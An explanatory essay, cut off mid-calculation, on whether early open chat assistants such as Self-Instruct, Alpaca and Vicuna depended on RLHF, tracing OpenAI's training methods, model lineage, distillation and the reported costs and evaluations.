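# Whether open chat assistants needed RLHF: Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Vicuna and their successors

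## How chat assistants are trained, and which early models used RLHF

A chat assistant is a language model that holds a conversation, answers questions and carries out written instructions. Developers usually build one in two stages. First they train a base model, which learns only to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Then they train it further, on far less data, to behave as an assistant. For the second stage of its best-known early assistants, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that came out of its research on AI safety. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly.

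In March 2023 a group at Stanford University built an assistant without collecting human preferences or using reinforcement learning. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Alpaca* how they spent less than $600 turning LLaMA, a base model that Meta had recently released, into a model that follows instructions. They trained it to imitate 52,000 example answers. Those answers, however, came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had been trained with RLHF. Vicuna, which other researchers released the same month, imitated ChatGPT, which had also been trained with RLHF.

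The episode suggests equally well that an assistant can do without RLHF and that it can borrow the results of another developer's RLHF. People still dispute whether useful open assistants (ones that outsiders can download and run) would have appeared about as soon if nobody had developed RLHF. Much of the answer depends on how a handful of models with confusingly similar names were trained.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

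The base model behind OpenAI's first assistants was GPT-3, whose largest version, davinci, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A base model continues text, so it may continue a request instead of answering it. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested davinci on a range of standard language tasks, with and without the word "Answer" at the end of each prompt. Without it, the share of usable answers fell sharply on most of the datasets. The model could do many of the tasks, but it needed a cue that an answer came next.

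*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used their work to train a family of models called InstructGPT in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts and, for every prompt, the answer they thought the model should give. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers.

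For the second step the researchers collected preferences. They took about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, had their models produce between four and nine answers to each, and asked contractors to rank the answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the number of comparisons was many times the number of prompts. OpenAI used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. If a contractor preferred answer a to answer b for prompt x, the loss on that pair (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

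−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward model that scores the two answers equally gives the contractor's choice a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. If it puts a two points above b, the probability is 88% and the loss 0.13. Only the difference between scores matters. The target was also a noisy one, since contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

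The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human-written or human-ranked answers. The assistant answered each prompt, the reward model scored the answer in place of the contractors, and the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the assistant drifted from the supervised model of the first step. Without a constraint like this, training against an imperfect scorer tends to produce high-scoring answers that read badly.

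The second and third steps are what people usually call RLHF, and contractors preferred the resulting model to one trained with the first step alone. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their supervised model by its reward-model score, so preference data slightly influenced even the "supervised" model in their comparisons.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's public announcement of InstructGPT, reports that this training procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data that went into the base model. It suggests that the procedure "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is roughly right, most of the expense of building an assistant is in the base model, and it is less surprising that developers could do so much with a few hundred dollars once Meta had supplied one.

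### Distillation, and two senses of "without preference data"

A builder who can query an existing assistant has no need to hire contractors to write demonstrations. The existing assistant, the teacher, can write them. For each prompt x in some collection, the builder samples an answer y from the teacher. Then the builder trains a new model, the student, to make those answers likely, by minimising

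−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), p is the probability that the student gives it after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and the sum runs over all the tokens of the answer. A token to which the student had given a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it had given 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore pulls hardest where the student would have been least likely to write what the teacher wrote.

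This is text distillation. Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the word has an older, narrower meaning. In classic knowledge distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher produced. Matching the teacher's distribution over whole answers would mean summing over every answer it could give, which is not feasible, so a standard approximation puts all the weight on a single answer that the teacher generated. This gives the formula above. More recently, the word has taken on an accusing tone, from news about companies that extract training data from rivals' models against their wishes. In *The distillation panic*, an essay of May 2026, Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attacks" because distillation in general is a core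 and ordinary technique.

The formula for text distillation is the same as the formula for supervised fine-tuning on answers that people wrote; only the source of y differs. The description "only supervised learning" therefore leaves out where the answers came from and what shaped the model that produced them. If RLHF has made a teacher more likely to give answers of a certain kind, its samples contain more of those answers, and the student learns to give them too. The student can thus pick up some of the behavior that the reward model favored without being trained with a reward model itself. Habits of style can transfer without anyone choosing them. For example, Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's, as text-davinci-003's were.

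Alpaca's builders collected no preference data, but the model they relied on as a teacher had been made using such data. The first fact matters for estimating what it costs to copy a good assistant that already exists. It is nearly irrelevant to the question of what would have happened without RLHF, because the teacher would then have been a different model.

Alpaca's teacher had RLHF, but this doesn't show that Alpaca needed RLHF. A teacher trained only on human demonstrations might have taught LLaMA almost as well. Deciding that takes a comparison between students of different teachers, or between students and assistants with no such teacher. Either comparison requires knowing which teachers had gone through RLHF.

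### Which OpenAI models used RLHF

In 2022 it was hard to find out which models used RLHF. That January, OpenAI presented InstructGPT as the product of RLHF and said that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the paid interface through which programmers use its models. It added in a footnote that the models customers received were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. Few people gave the footnote much weight. Many readers thought text-davinci-002, the leading model on the API for much of 2022, was an RLHF model, and some alignment researchers spent months attributing its oddities to RLHF while nobody corrected them.

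OpenAI clarified the matter late in the year on a page called "Model index for researchers". It has since removed the page, but archived copies survive, and at least two papers, Ye and colleagues' study and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reproduce the relevant entries. The two papers agree on text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, the two models they both list. The table combines their entries with what OpenAI published about ChatGPT.

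| Model | Starting point | Further training | Human ratings or rankings? | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | none (base model) | no | no |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME | yes | no |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a base model for text and code | FeedME | yes | no |
| text-davinci-003 | not specified (the model is itself an improved version of text-davinci-002) | PPO against a reward model | yes | yes |
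| ChatGPT | a model in the GPT-3.5 series | supervised fine-tuning, then PPO against a reward model | yes | yes |

OpenAI's first instruction-following product, a beta version of InstructGPT offered to customers in January 2021, was trained without RLHF. OpenAI used supervised learning on prompts and demonstrations that contractors had written, and later replaced the model.

The last two rows of the table are straightforward. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes text-davinci-003 as a true RLHF model, unlike text-davinci-002. Scale was in a position to know something about this, since OpenAI had recruited some of its contractors through the company. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) reported using the same methods as for InstructGPT but collecting the data differently. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed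 these with the InstructGPT data. The trainers could look at a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's side, so these demonstrations were not purely human either. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reward modelling and PPO.

FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", is the borderline case. Labelers scored samples of model output from 1 to 7 for overall quality. OpenAI kept the samples that scored 7, added demonstrations that people had written, and fine-tuned the model on both with supervised learning. As in RLHF, people judge the model's answers, but here their scores only determine which of those answers are used for training. The method doesn't need a reward model to score new answers, and without one, the supply of approved samples is limited by how many answers people rate. By contrast, PPO used a reward model to keep improving InstructGPT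 on 31,000 prompts that had no labels.

When a developer repeatedly samples answers, rates them and trains on the best, some alignment researchers call this a simple form of reinforcement learning, because it pushes the model towards whatever earns high ratings. Others call it imitation with a quality threshold, because if all sufficiently good answers get the same top rating, the model learns to produce a typical one and training doesn't push it to do better. Rejection sampling is similar, but a reward model rather than a person picks the answers to train on. Lambert's *Lecture 2* presents it as the last step on the simplest route from a base model to a preference-tuned one, with reinforcement learning as the more powerful replacement for that step. It seems sensible to separate whether a model went through RLHF from whether it depended on human preference data. text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002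 did not go through RLHF, but they did depend on human preference data, because a rating of 7 out of 7 is a human preference about a model's answer.

It is also unclear from the public record whether any of the samples that scored 7 came from models trained with PPO. When asked who wrote them, Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT project, answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models, if any. That mix could have included the PPO models of the InstructGPT paper, which OpenAI had by January 2022, before text-davinci-002 came out later that year. If it did, text-davinci-002 was partly distilled from an RLHF model, much as Alpaca later was. This makes text-davinci-002 poor evidence both of what an assistant can be without RLHF and of what RLHF does. Davinci is the only model in the table free of such complications.

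Comparisons between neighbouring rows also don't isolate the effect of a training method. text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 share a method but start from different base models. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are more closely related, but OpenAI warned that it generally used the best data available at the time, so even two models trained with the same method might have had different data. Ye and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of nine kinds of language-understanding task. This is weak evidence about PPO, because the models' training data may have differed and because such tasks (labelling parts of speech, for instance) are not what people mostly want from an assistant.

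### Five ways to depend on an RLHF model

An assistant can depend on an RLHF model in at least five ways. The most obvious is training on the model's answers, but an assistant built without them can still depend on an RLHF model in other ways.

1. The assistant may learn from the RLHF model's answers. Alpaca did, and this is distillation in the sense above.

2. It may learn from prompts that the RLHF model's users wrote, even if somebody else supplies the answers. People ask different things of a model that follows instructions than of one that merely continues text, and a record of what they ask is valuable. OpenAI itself ran into this. It had contractors write prompts for the very first InstructGPT model because customers were not yet sending GPT-3 many plain instructions, and once that model was in use it collected its customers' prompts to train the next ones. The example also shows the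 limits of this kind of dependence, because that first model was a purely supervised one, and because contractors managed to write thousands of serviceable prompts without it.

3. It may depend on the RLHF model's verdicts. A builder can ask a strong model to say which of two answers is better and train on the result, or use it to throw out bad examples, or let it judge which version of the assistant to release. The price is a strong temptation. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one from a model such as GPT-4o less than a cent. In the last of these uses no word from the judge ever enters the training data, yet its tastes influence which version survives.

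4. The base model may have the RLHF model's text in its pretraining data. Once ChatGPT was public, people began to post its answers on the web, and a base model whose developers gathered web text after that may have absorbed a good many examples of how an assistant talks. Its developers may not know how many. GPT-3 dates from 2020, before any of OpenAI's instruction-following models reached customers, so experiments on GPT-3 escape this worry. Experiments on recent base models do not.

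5. Finally, there is the example that the RLHF model set. InstructGPT and ChatGPT made it plain that a language model could become a general assistant and that a great many people wanted one. Taori and colleagues acknowledge a debt of this kind when they thank OpenAI for "paving the path and showing what can be achieved".

Some of these influences are much easier to test than others. A researcher can replace a teacher model's answers with human ones, write new prompts, hire human judges or choose a base model from before 2021, and then see how much worse the assistant gets. But no such experiment can remove the example ChatGPT set. A team that trained only on human writing in 2023 still knew that ChatGPT worked, and how much that knowledge helped is a matter for historical argument.

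## Self-Instruct: GPT-3 trained on its own instructions

Three months before Alpaca, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) described an instruction follower that avoided nearly all of these influences. The researchers had GPT-3 write some 52,000 instructions with answers, then trained the same GPT-3 on them. The model was davinci, whose pretraining data predates OpenAI's assistants. The researchers wrote the starting examples themselves, and people judged the results. They also knew what InstructGPT could do and wanted a public method that came close to it. Otherwise, Self-Instruct is about the closest the early record comes to an instruction follower made without human preference data.

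### How GPT-3 wrote its own training data

The process starts from 175 seed tasks, which the researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote by hand. Each has an instruction and one example output, plus an input if the task needs one. For example, "Sort the given list ascendingly" needs a list as its input, while a request for exercises that reduce belly fat needs no input. These 175 tasks are the only demonstrations that people wrote for the training data.

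Base models follow instructions poorly but continue lists well, so each prompt gives GPT-3 a list of tasks to extend. It opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", shows eight numbered instructions and ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list until it reaches Task 16, so one prompt can yield up to seven new instructions, such as "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic." Six of the eight examples come from the seed tasks, and the other two are instructions GPT-3 wrote earlier, which add variety.

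The program then determines whether the new instruction describes a classification task, whose answer comes from a small fixed set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". To do this, it prompts GPT-3 with 31 example instructions and their correct answers (12 yes, 19 no), followed by the new instruction. For the quotation task, the answer is no.

GPT-3 now writes an example for the instruction. The prompt contains several other tasks with their inputs and outputs, then the new instruction, and GPT-3 writes an input followed by an output. In this case it made up a topic, "The importance of being honest", and then an answer, "Honesty is the first chapter in the book of wisdom", which it credited to Thomas Jefferson.

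Writing the input before the label caused trouble for classification tasks. When GPT-3 wrote sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors, they usually had no errors, and a model trained on them could learn to answer "correct" every time. For these tasks, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 name the possible labels first and then write an input to fit each one. Given an instruction to find out whether a text is for or against abortion, for example, it wrote the label "Pro-abortion" and then a sentence defending a woman's right to choose.

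A filter then removes near-duplicates. A new instruction joins the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how far two texts use the same words in the same order. If the texts have m and n words, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both (in the same order, with gaps allowed) has L words, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

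which is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no word in common. The quotation instruction has 11 words. Suppose GPT-3 later wrote "Give me a quote from a famous scientist on this topic." Ten of the 11 words match, the score is 20/22, or 0.91, and the filter rejects it. "Tell me a joke on this topic" has seven words, of which five match. It scores 10/18, or 0.56, and stays.

Cruder rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs (which GPT-3 could not process), outputs that repeat the input, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. None of the rules checks whether an answer is right. No person or reward model rates the answers either, so the pipeline uses no human preference data.

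The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service, with two passes over the data. For the quotation task, the prompt is the instruction followed by the topic, and GPT-3 learns to produce the line credited to Jefferson. The researchers varied the prompt layout, for instance by sometimes leaving out the word "Task:", so that the model would not depend on one format. They paid about $600 to generate the data and $338 for the fine-tuning.

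### Why faulty examples still worked

The dataset has 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances (an instance is one input with its output, and some instructions have several). The instructions are fairly different from the seeds, with more than half scoring below 0.3 on ROUGE-L against the most similar seed. The outputs average only 19 words, so they resemble worksheet answers more than a chat assistant's replies.

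The generated examples are also often wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 instructions with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. In one failure, GPT-3 answered the instruction "What is your salary?" with Python code that returns a salary. In another, it answered "The house on fire! go!" with directions for fetching a pan of water from the kitchen.

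Nearly half of the training examples were faulty, but Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty ones still had the right format or were partly correct. GPT-3 could improve by training on them because its main problem was the form of its responses. Given an instruction, it usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Suppose a training example asks for the capital of Australia and gives the answer "Sydney". Training on it makes the model more likely to follow a question with a short answer of the right kind and then stop. It also makes the model more likely to state a falsehood, but that harm concerns one fact, while almost every example in the dataset trains the model to respond in the right form.

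This explanation assumes that GPT-3 could already do many of the tasks and mainly needed training to do them on request. Two of the results fit that assumption. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on the 175 seed tasks alone, 31% of its responses to new instructions earned the top rating from a human judge, while none did without this training. On a benchmark of conventional language tasks, the gains levelled off after only hundreds of instructions. So few examples would hardly have been enough to teach GPT-3 the tasks from scratch.

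A later experiment suggests that some kinds of noise do more harm than others. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) converts LIMA, a small, carefully chosen set of instructions and answers, into text that looks garbled to people. Models trained on the garbled version won 48.82% of comparisons against models trained on the original, close to an even split. Models trained with random or empty instructions did much worse. So the wording can apparently be badly garbled as long as the answer still relates to the instruction. "Sydney" meets that condition and the Python code about a salary arguably doesn't, but such mismatches seem to have been the minority in the Self-Instruct data.

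Wang and colleagues described two extreme hypotheses about human feedback. The first is that it is indispensable because it teaches models things they did not learn in pretraining. The second is that base models already know instructions well from pretraining, and human feedback is a light adjustment that another process might replace. They guessed that the truth is closer to the second, particularly for large models. They counted demonstrations as well as preferences as human feedback, so their guess covers more than RLHF.

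### How the tuned model compared with OpenAI's

The researchers tested the resulting model in two ways. The first test used the 119 test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of conventional language tasks, many of them classification. Each task had 100 instances, and answers were scored by their ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. For the second test, members of the team wrote 252 new instructions of the kind users might give, on subjects such as email, social media and programming. Two of the people who wrote them then graded every model's responses without knowing which model had produced them. They gave an A to a valid and satisfying response, a B to an acceptable one with minor flaws, a C to one with significant errors, and a D to an irrelevant or invalid one.

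The table gives the main results, with the grades as the 2023 conference version of *Self-Instruct* reports them.

| Model | Score on Super-NaturalInstructions | Graded A | Graded A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 29% | 41% |
| GPT-3 trained on its own data (Self-Instruct) | 39.9 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-3 trained on both | 51.6 | 33% | 54% |
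| text-davinci-001 | 40.8 | 51% | 69% |
| text-davinci-002 | not tested | 67% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | not tested | 76% | 88% |

GPT-3's rise from 6.8 to 39.9 is the paper's headline result, but it exaggerates how much the model learned. Much of the 33-point gain probably came from learning to stop after answering. If a task's reference answer is the single word "positive", a model that outputs only "positive" scores 100. If it adds 50 more words, L is 1, m + n is 52, and the score is about 4. GPT-3 tended to ramble in this way, and the researchers did not cut its answers short. T5-LM, a base model with 11 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 25.7 on the same test without instruction tuning, though it is unlikely to be several times better than GPT-3 at these tasks.

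The human grades are stronger evidence, because a judge can recognize a correct answer at the beginning of a response. Judges rated only one of GPT-3's 252 responses at least acceptable, compared with 161 after Self-Instruct. The grades also show that the benchmark predicts usefulness poorly. Training on both datasets gave the best benchmark score in the table, but judges preferred the model trained on GPT-3's data alone.

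### Did Self-Instruct match InstructGPT?

The paper's abstract reports that the tuned model was "on par with" text-davinci-001 on Super-NaturalInstructions and 5 percentage points behind it in the human evaluation. text-davinci-001 was not trained with RLHF, so these results do not show that GPT-3 taught itself to match an RLHF model. Wang and colleagues say they chose it because its supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations was closest to their own set-up, though as a FeedME model it also depended on human preference data. Training GPT-3 on its own writing nearly matched supervised training on the work of OpenAI's contractors. That is impressive given the low cost, but it leaves open what reinforcement learning would have added.

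The comparison has other weaknesses. The 5-point gap amounts to 12 responses out of 252. Its standard error is about 4 points if the two sets of grades are treated as independent, so the true gap could be zero or well over 10 points. The published figures come from one of the two judges, although the other judge's grades showed the same trends. The judges agreed moderately on exact grades (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and better on whether a response was acceptable (0.75).

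The test may also have favored Self-Instruct a little. People from the same group wrote both the seed tasks and the 252 test instructions. On average, a seed's closest match among the test instructions scored 0.34 on ROUGE-L, compared with 0.21 for its closest match in Super-NaturalInstructions. Only one instruction appears word for word in both the seed and test sets ("answer the following question", with different questions), so the researchers did not leak the test into the training. But the seed and test writers probably had similar ideas of what a user might ask, an advantage OpenAI's contractors didn't have.

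All the tasks were also single requests. Nobody tested whether the model could hold a conversation, remember a correction or decline a dangerous request. Self-Instruct covered perhaps half of what later chat assistants were expected to do.

If a B counts as acceptable, the tuned model trailed text-davinci-002 by 19 points and text-davinci-003 by 24. Most of the larger gap was therefore already present with text-davinci-002, which was trained without reinforcement learning. Scores rose 14 points from text-davinci-001 to 002, then about 6 from 002 to 003, where OpenAI introduced PPO. That last gain is about 10 points if only an A counts. OpenAI changed several things at once between models, so these differences do not measure the effect of any single method. But they make it hard to attribute the whole shortfall of Self-Instruct to its lack of RLHF.

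To close the gap, Wang and colleagues suggested using human annotators to improve the generated data, or training a reward model to select the better generations, as in InstructGPT. Only the reward model would necessarily have brought human preferences back in, since the annotators could simply have corrected the answers.

### New answers from text-davinci-003

The paper's 2023 version includes a one-paragraph description of the experiment most relevant to RLHF. Wang and colleagues kept all of GPT-3's instructions and inputs, replaced its outputs with new ones from text-davinci-003, and trained GPT-3 on the result. The share of responses graded A rose from 44.4% to 54.4%, an increase of 25 out of 252 responses.

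More data from GPT-3 could not have produced this improvement. The share was 31.0% with only the seed tasks, and it rose to 36.9%, then 43.7% and finally 44.4% as the researchers added generated instructions. Nearly all of that rise came from the first 16,000 or so instructions, and more than tripling the data after that made almost no difference. The answers in the training data were limiting the model, and replacing them improved it immediately.

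The student, instructions, inputs and training method were the same in both runs, so the improvement must come from the answers, barring chance, which is unlikely to explain a difference more than twice its standard error. This confirms that a better teacher's advantages can pass to a student through text alone. GPT-3 with the new answers slightly outperformed text-davinci-001, which got an A for 51% of its responses, but remained far below its teacher, text-davinci-003, which got an A for 76%. The new answers closed only about a third of GPT-3's original gap with its teacher.

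The experiment can't show which of text-davinci-003's several advantages, including RLHF, led to the 10-point improvement. According to OpenAI's model index, text-davinci-003 was built on text-davinci-002, which was built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model than GPT-3, and its training used human demonstrations and highly rated samples as well as PPO. If the newer base model accounts for the improvement, then code-davinci-002, prompted with worked examples as in Self-Instruct, might have written equally useful answers, and the result would not be evidence for RLHF. If PPO accounts for it, the available training data would have been worse without RLHF.

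Jan Leike's account of text-davinci-003 is suggestive but not decisive. He said the model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. If so, RLHF would have improved the answers mainly in ways that raters like, such as completeness or tone, while their accuracy would have depended more on the base model. But an A in this evaluation required a response to be both valid and satisfying, so the grades don't separate the two. Leike was also comparing text-davinci-003 with its own base model, which was newer than GPT-3.

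Wang and colleagues did not do a further run with answers from text-davinci-002, which would have come much closer to isolating the effect of PPO, or one with answers from people, which would have shown whether any model was needed as a teacher. They took the result as a sign that others could improve such data with "human experts or distillation from better models". By the time this version of the paper appeared, Alpaca's builders had distilled from a better model, using text-davinci-003 to generate both the instructions and the answers.

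### Unnatural Instructions and the teacher without reinforcement learning

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month as Self-Instruct, had already used text-davinci-002 as a teacher in a similar pipeline. Each prompt gave the model three examples, and the model wrote a fourth. The pipeline needed only 15 human-written examples, taken from the training set of Super-NaturalInstructions. Text-davinci-002 wrote 68,478 examples, and automatic rephrasing brought the total to 240,670.

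The quality was similar to that of GPT-3's data. Of 200 examples that the researchers checked, 56.5% were correct, and many of the others were still informative. According to one instruction, the input would be a list of countries and their capitals with clues, but it contained only a single clue, about a capital city on two continents. The researchers marked the example as incorrect because the list was missing. The output, "Istanbul, Turkey", fits the continents in the clue, although the capital of Turkey is Ankara.

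Honovich and colleagues trained T5-LM on 64,000 of these examples and compared it with the same model trained on 64,000 human-curated examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on machine-written data scored slightly lower on the Super-NaturalInstructions test set, 51.9 against 54.0, but higher on LMentry, a benchmark of basic language abilities, 42.0 against 34.6. Each machine-written example cost about two cents, while the researchers estimated that a human-written one would cost 50 cents or more. Text-davinci-002 was not trained with reinforcement learning, so these results are some evidence that a builder could have found an adequate teacher model without RLHF. But its training method, FeedME, did use human preferences, so the results are not evidence that a builder could have managed without them.

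An experiment in the same paper seems to contradict Self-Instruct. The researchers used different models to generate datasets of 2,000 examples, then scored the students trained on them on Super-NaturalInstructions. When text-davinci-002 wrote the instructions, inputs and outputs, the student scored 48.7. When GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs and text-davinci-002 wrote the outputs, the student scored 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote the outputs too, the student scored 4.1. Honovich and colleagues concluded that a base model can invent good tasks, but that writing the answers seems to require some instruction tuning.

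Yet in Self-Instruct, GPT-3 wrote all the answers and the result was a working model. The prompts probably explain the difference. In *Unnatural Instructions*, the model saw the instruction, the input and any constraints on the form of the answer, followed by the word "Output:", but no finished tasks to imitate. GPT-3 often began with the correct answer and then drifted into repetitions or tangents, which also went into the training data. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 first saw several finished tasks, and the program cut it off as soon as it started a new one. Honovich and colleagues thought that some cleanup of the outputs might solve the problem. The score of 4.1 therefore mostly reflects the use of a base model as if it were already an assistant. Builders who used a tuned teacher didn't need to take this kind of care, which was convenient in 2022, but those with good prompts could do without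 one.

Better teacher models probably produced better data. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which has the same first author as Self-Instruct, Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of a dozen datasets. They then had GPT-4 judge each trained model's answers against those of text-davinci-003. The win rate rose with each stronger teacher, from 5.0% with the Self-Instruct data (generated by GPT-3) to 8.4% with Unnatural Instructions (text-davinci-002) and 21.9% with Alpaca's data (text-davinci-003).

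The judge's verdicts need some discounting because, across the datasets, they correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the number of different tokens in a student's answers. Alpaca's training answers are more than twice as long as those in the other two sets, so length may explain a good part of Alpaca's lead. It less obviously explains the smaller gap between the other two, because Unnatural Instructions has the shortest answers of all.

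Benchmarks with fixed answers do not reward length in the same way, and training on the Self-Instruct data lowered LLaMA's score on all five that Wang, Ivison and colleagues report for these datasets. Its score fell from 42.3 to 30.4 on a broad test of factual knowledge and from 28.6 to 12.5 on a programming test. The researchers suspect that the cause was the poor quality of data from a weaker model. If they are right, the noise that did GPT-3 so little damage hurt LLaMA more because LLaMA could already give better answers than those in the data. A stronger base model that wrote its own data might avoid the problem, and Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) soon extended the Self-Instruct method in that direction in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*.

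Training on self-generated data did not reduce toxic output either. On prompts designed to draw out hateful text about various groups, the untuned LLaMA produced toxic output 83% of the time. That rose to 89% after training on the Self-Instruct data, compared with 56% after Unnatural Instructions and 58% after Alpaca. GPT-3 had never learned to avoid such output, so there is no reason to expect its examples to teach another model to avoid it. But using a teacher trained with RLHF did not guarantee an improvement. After training on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming examples also generated by text-davinci-003, LLaMA produced toxic output 92% of the time, presumably because requests for code seldom call for a refusal.

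## Alpaca: LLaMA trained on the answers of an RLHF model

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Like GPT-3, LLaMA was a base model, and Meta warned users to phrase each prompt so that the answer was its natural continuation. A user who wanted a poem did better to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" than to ask for one. Simon Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, called this "an enormous usability problem". On 13 March Taori and colleagues released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model (7 billion parameters) that accepts plain requests. They adapted the method of Self-Instruct, which had fine-tuned GPT-3 on data that GPT-3 itself generated. For Alpaca, they generated the data with text-davinci-003 and fine-tuned LLaMA on it.

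### One prompt for up to 16 examples

Self-Instruct used separate prompts to write instructions, sort them and add examples, so seven tasks could take 15 prompts. The Stanford team used a single prompt that could return 16 finished examples.

That prompt, which Willison reproduces, begins with a page of requirements. The model must write 20 varied tasks, avoid repeating verbs, mix questions with commands, and keep each answer under 100 words. It must also avoid tasks that a language model cannot do, such as waking somebody at 5pm. Next come three of the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, with their answers. In Willison's example, the tasks are to explain the idiom "black sheep", write a haiku about summer and recommend a film for the weekend. The prompt ends with "4. Instruction:", and text-davinci-003 writes the fourth task with its input and answer, then the fifth, and so on. Stanford's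 published code stops the model when it reaches number 20, so each call produces at most 16 new tasks.

Written requirements are of little use with a base model, which may continue a list of rules by adding more rules. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to do what a prompt asks, so the Alpaca team could ask directly for things that Self-Instruct had to get indirectly. For example, it asked for variety instead of mixing earlier output into the prompts.

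The team also dropped the separate handling of classification tasks that had balanced the labels within each task. Alpaca's data has one example per instruction, so there were no labels to balance within a task, although the teacher model could still produce one label more often than others across many tasks.

These shortcuts required a teacher that could follow instructions, but it did not need to be trained with RLHF. Unnatural Instructions had already used text-davinci-002, which was not trained with RLHF, in a similar way.

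The filters were as crude as before, and none checked whether an answer was correct. The program discarded an instruction if it had three words or fewer, mentioned things like images, music or maps, or scored above 0.7 on ROUGE-L against an instruction already in the pool. It also discarded instructions that began "Write a program", because it was often unclear whether the answer should be the program or its result.

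The dataset had 52,002 examples, about 40% of them with an input. For training, Stanford put a fixed sentence before each instruction to introduce it and ask for a response that completed it. Stanford trained LLaMA on the data for three passes in batches of 128, or about 1,200 parameter updates.

### What the $600 covered

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | about $600 | under $500 |
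| Fine-tuning | $338 | under $100 |

Alpaca's total data cost was lower than Self-Instruct's by only a sixth or somewhat more, although Taori and colleagues credit their simpler pipeline with a large saving. Each Alpaca example cost up to 1 cent, compared with about 0.7 cents for Self-Instruct, which produced more examples. But Alpaca's answers were more than twice as long, so the team got more text for its money.

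Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight A100s, the Nvidia chips then common in data centers. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) needed less than a quarter of that chip time to train a model of the same size on the same data, taking 80 minutes on four A100s. Alpaca cost less to fine-tune than the GPT-3 model in Self-Instruct, partly because LLaMA 7B has a twenty-fifth as many parameters.

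The $600 was the cost of making one more assistant when LLaMA and text-davinci-003 already existed. The largest cost it leaves out is LLaMA's pretraining, which Meta paid for. OpenAI paid for the teacher, including its base model and human feedback. The seed tasks came free from the University of Washington. The figure also excludes the work of five doctoral students and three faculty members, who finished the project in under two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

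Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, told The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". This is easy to believe, given the small number of parameter adjustments.

### Ninety wins against 89

The five students who built Alpaca did a blind comparison of its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on prompts from the Self-Instruct test set. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team was "quite surprised", given how small the model was.

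A sample of 179 cannot establish that two models are equal. If each really wins half the time, the standard error of the observed win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 179) ≈ 0.037

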